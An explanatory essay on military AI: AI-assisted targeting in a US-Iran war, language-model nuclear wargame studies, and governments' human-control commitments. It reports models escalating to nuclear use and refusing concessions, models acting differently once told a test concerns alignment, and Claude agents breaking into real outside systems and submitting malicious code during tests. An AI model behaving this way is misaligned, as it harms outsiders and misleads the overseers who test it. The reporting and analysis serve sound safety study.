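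The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes the main tools. Anduril's Lattice combined sensor data. Palantir's Maven Smart System merged hundreds of intelligence sources and suggested which targets to hit first, using Anthropic's Claude model for additional reasoning.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley told the US Senate that people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get an aircrew top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats. AI tools converted the information to a lower level of secrecy and delivered it in two or three seconds, according to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026). Conley said that people were "on the loop", meaning that they supervised the process without carrying out every step.

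Choosing targets now takes far fewer people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several years ago an American army corps used the AI system Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. In Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

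Suppose a team handles 1,000 targets in a day, with each member working 12 hours. A team of 2,000 can spend 24 hours of work on each target, while a team of 20 can spend about 14 minutes. The actual staffing in Iran was different. More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war.

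The last stage has changed least. Aircraft still have to fly to their targets, and the US military still plans its daily air missions on a 72-hour cycle. CSET thinks AI could shorten this cycle, but the necessary data is often kept in slides and spreadsheets that only one unit can use.

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged assumptions and that AI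 can speed up this kind of error.

### Faster strikes and slow politics

Faster targeting did not bring a faster political result. Cooper said that US forces had achieved their military objectives in under forty days, and by July he had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

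The war is weak evidence about a crisis between great powers. The United States chose when to start, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American president facing China or Russia would also have to consider how much time the other side thought it had.

AI could give leaders more time to decide in some cases. A missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts need 15 minutes to check a warning, a president has at most 15 minutes left to decide. If AI could check it reliably in one minute, the president would have up to 29. However, AI could also let the attacker prepare in an hour instead of three days. Since those preparations also warn the other side, leaders might have much less time to prevent an attack, even if they had longer to consider the final alarm.

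### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested how AI might behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. In each simulation, eight fictional countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. They could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ten times in each of three scenarios.

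All five models escalated at the start, even when the scenario contained no conflict, and built up their forces although they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent.

The study's main measure, an escalation score, is less informative. It gives 4 points for a show of strength, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack, which means a model can score higher through many small gestures than through violence. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without taking any violent action, while Llama 2 averaged 4.4 despite occasionally using nuclear weapons.

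Payne's February 2026 study used newer models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne ran 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline.

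| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The win columns leave out games in which a model played itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Eight of the 30 options were concessions or forms of surrender, and no model chose any of them. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

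GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. But both of its all-out wars were accidents. The game software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the move knew that the change was unintended.

The rules probably caused much of this aggression. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Real countries do not win land simply by escalating further than their rivals. Payne also reports that in every game about rising and declining powers, the models produced arguments for acting before their chance disappeared. This resembles German reasoning in 1914, but the scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

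The deadlines in Payne's games also don't show how leaders act when they have to hurry, because a model near the deadline could reason for as long as before. The difference was that a defeat would soon be final. The result is therefore better evidence about preventive war than about a president with ten minutes to answer a warning. The games with deadlines also had different storylines from those without, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadline.

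In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models separate questions instead of playing out a crisis, and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, varied which real country the leader governed, and asked every question five times. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

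The length of Payne's games explains part of the difference. They averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it. That is half the rate Payne found, so the scoring rules or the choice of models must also matter.

The instability of the models' answers is more worrying for anyone who wants their advice. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and something milder in others, so a leader who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice.

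Models may also behave better when they know someone is testing them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the question began with a sentence announcing a test of alignment with human values. The chance of success mattered most to 17 models without that sentence, but civilian deaths mattered most to 12 when it was added.

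These experiments let models make the decisions, which hardly anyone proposes for real nuclear crises. A model is more likely to affect a crisis by helping to write the options a leader sees, and none of the four studies tested whether a model's advice would change a person's decision. The best models of late 2026 are newer than those tested and may behave differently.

### Attacks that no government ordered

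AI agents have already attacked real targets by mistake. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

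During a separate UK AI Security Institute test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the test and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model attacked no less often, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

People had asked for attacks in these tests, so the incidents do not show that AI agents start hacking without a reason. But nobody had ordered an attack on an outsider. If an armed force tested or used similar agents, the same mistake could lead to an intrusion into a rival's missile-warning network. The rival would see the intrusion but not know whether anyone had intended it, like the opponent in Payne's games after an accident.

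### Could a war start by accident?

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race in military AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and could tempt governments to let machines decide on a nuclear launch. They think weaker states that are losing ground might be most tempted. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. It was built to order retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders, though by most accounts a small crew in a bunker would still have made the final decision.

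Automation can also make a threat more believable, because a leader has less chance to call it off. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggests this. A government might therefore automate part of its response to deter an attack, even if it had enough time to decide without a machine. If its rival did the same, a false alarm or a stray intrusion could set off two automatic responses before either leader understood what had happened.

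One reply is that wars are rarely accidental. The leaders of 1914 knew they were risking a general war. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, but the United States and Iran did not fight a full-scale war afterward. Even in Payne's games, the two accidental all-out wars happened only after GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme nuclear action. Accidents seem to be most dangerous when leaders have already taken great risks on purpose.

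The *Vincennes* case also shows that people can badly misread a situation without AI. O'Connor notes that later investigations attributed the shootdown to mistakes by an overwhelmed crew. AI might have helped the crew recognize the aircraft as an airliner or made them surer that it was not, depending on how good the system was.

In her 2025 contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that advanced AI could make crises safer. Crises often escalate because governments misread each other, and AI could forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to its economy. Rival governments could keep their own systems but agree on common assumptions and formats, so that their forecasts would be more alike. Kreps accepts that a government that shares information might lose out to one that keeps its secrets, and that errors could build up if leaders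 trust the forecasts too much.

Payne's results give some reason for doubt. The models often predicted each other's moves fairly well, but they could fail badly when a deadline approached. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly made threats it did not carry out. Gemini forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. Kreps had more capable future systems in mind, but they too would have few real nuclear crises to learn from.

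These replies suggest that machines are unlikely to start a great-power war entirely by themselves. More plausibly, an AI system could cause a confusing incident during a crisis that leaders had already allowed to become dangerous. The leaders would then need to investigate, but faster weapons might lead them to believe they had no time to do so.

### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but it was not a treaty and came with no verification. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some form of this commitment, all except Israel and North Korea.

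After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. These arrangements are closer to the Cold War hotline than to arms control. A government could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an intrusion, but this would help only if its rival believed it. The government might also first have to learn of the incident from a private company.

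Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

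Bessent's version is much broader than the 2024 commitment, which covers only the use of nuclear weapons and leaves out warning systems, cyberattacks and conventional strikes. But it might change little even if it were put in writing. During the Iran war, Cooper promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after a few seconds satisfies that promise. A rule that set a minimum review time would be stricter, but a rival could not easily check compliance, and both sides would be tempted to drop the rule in a war.
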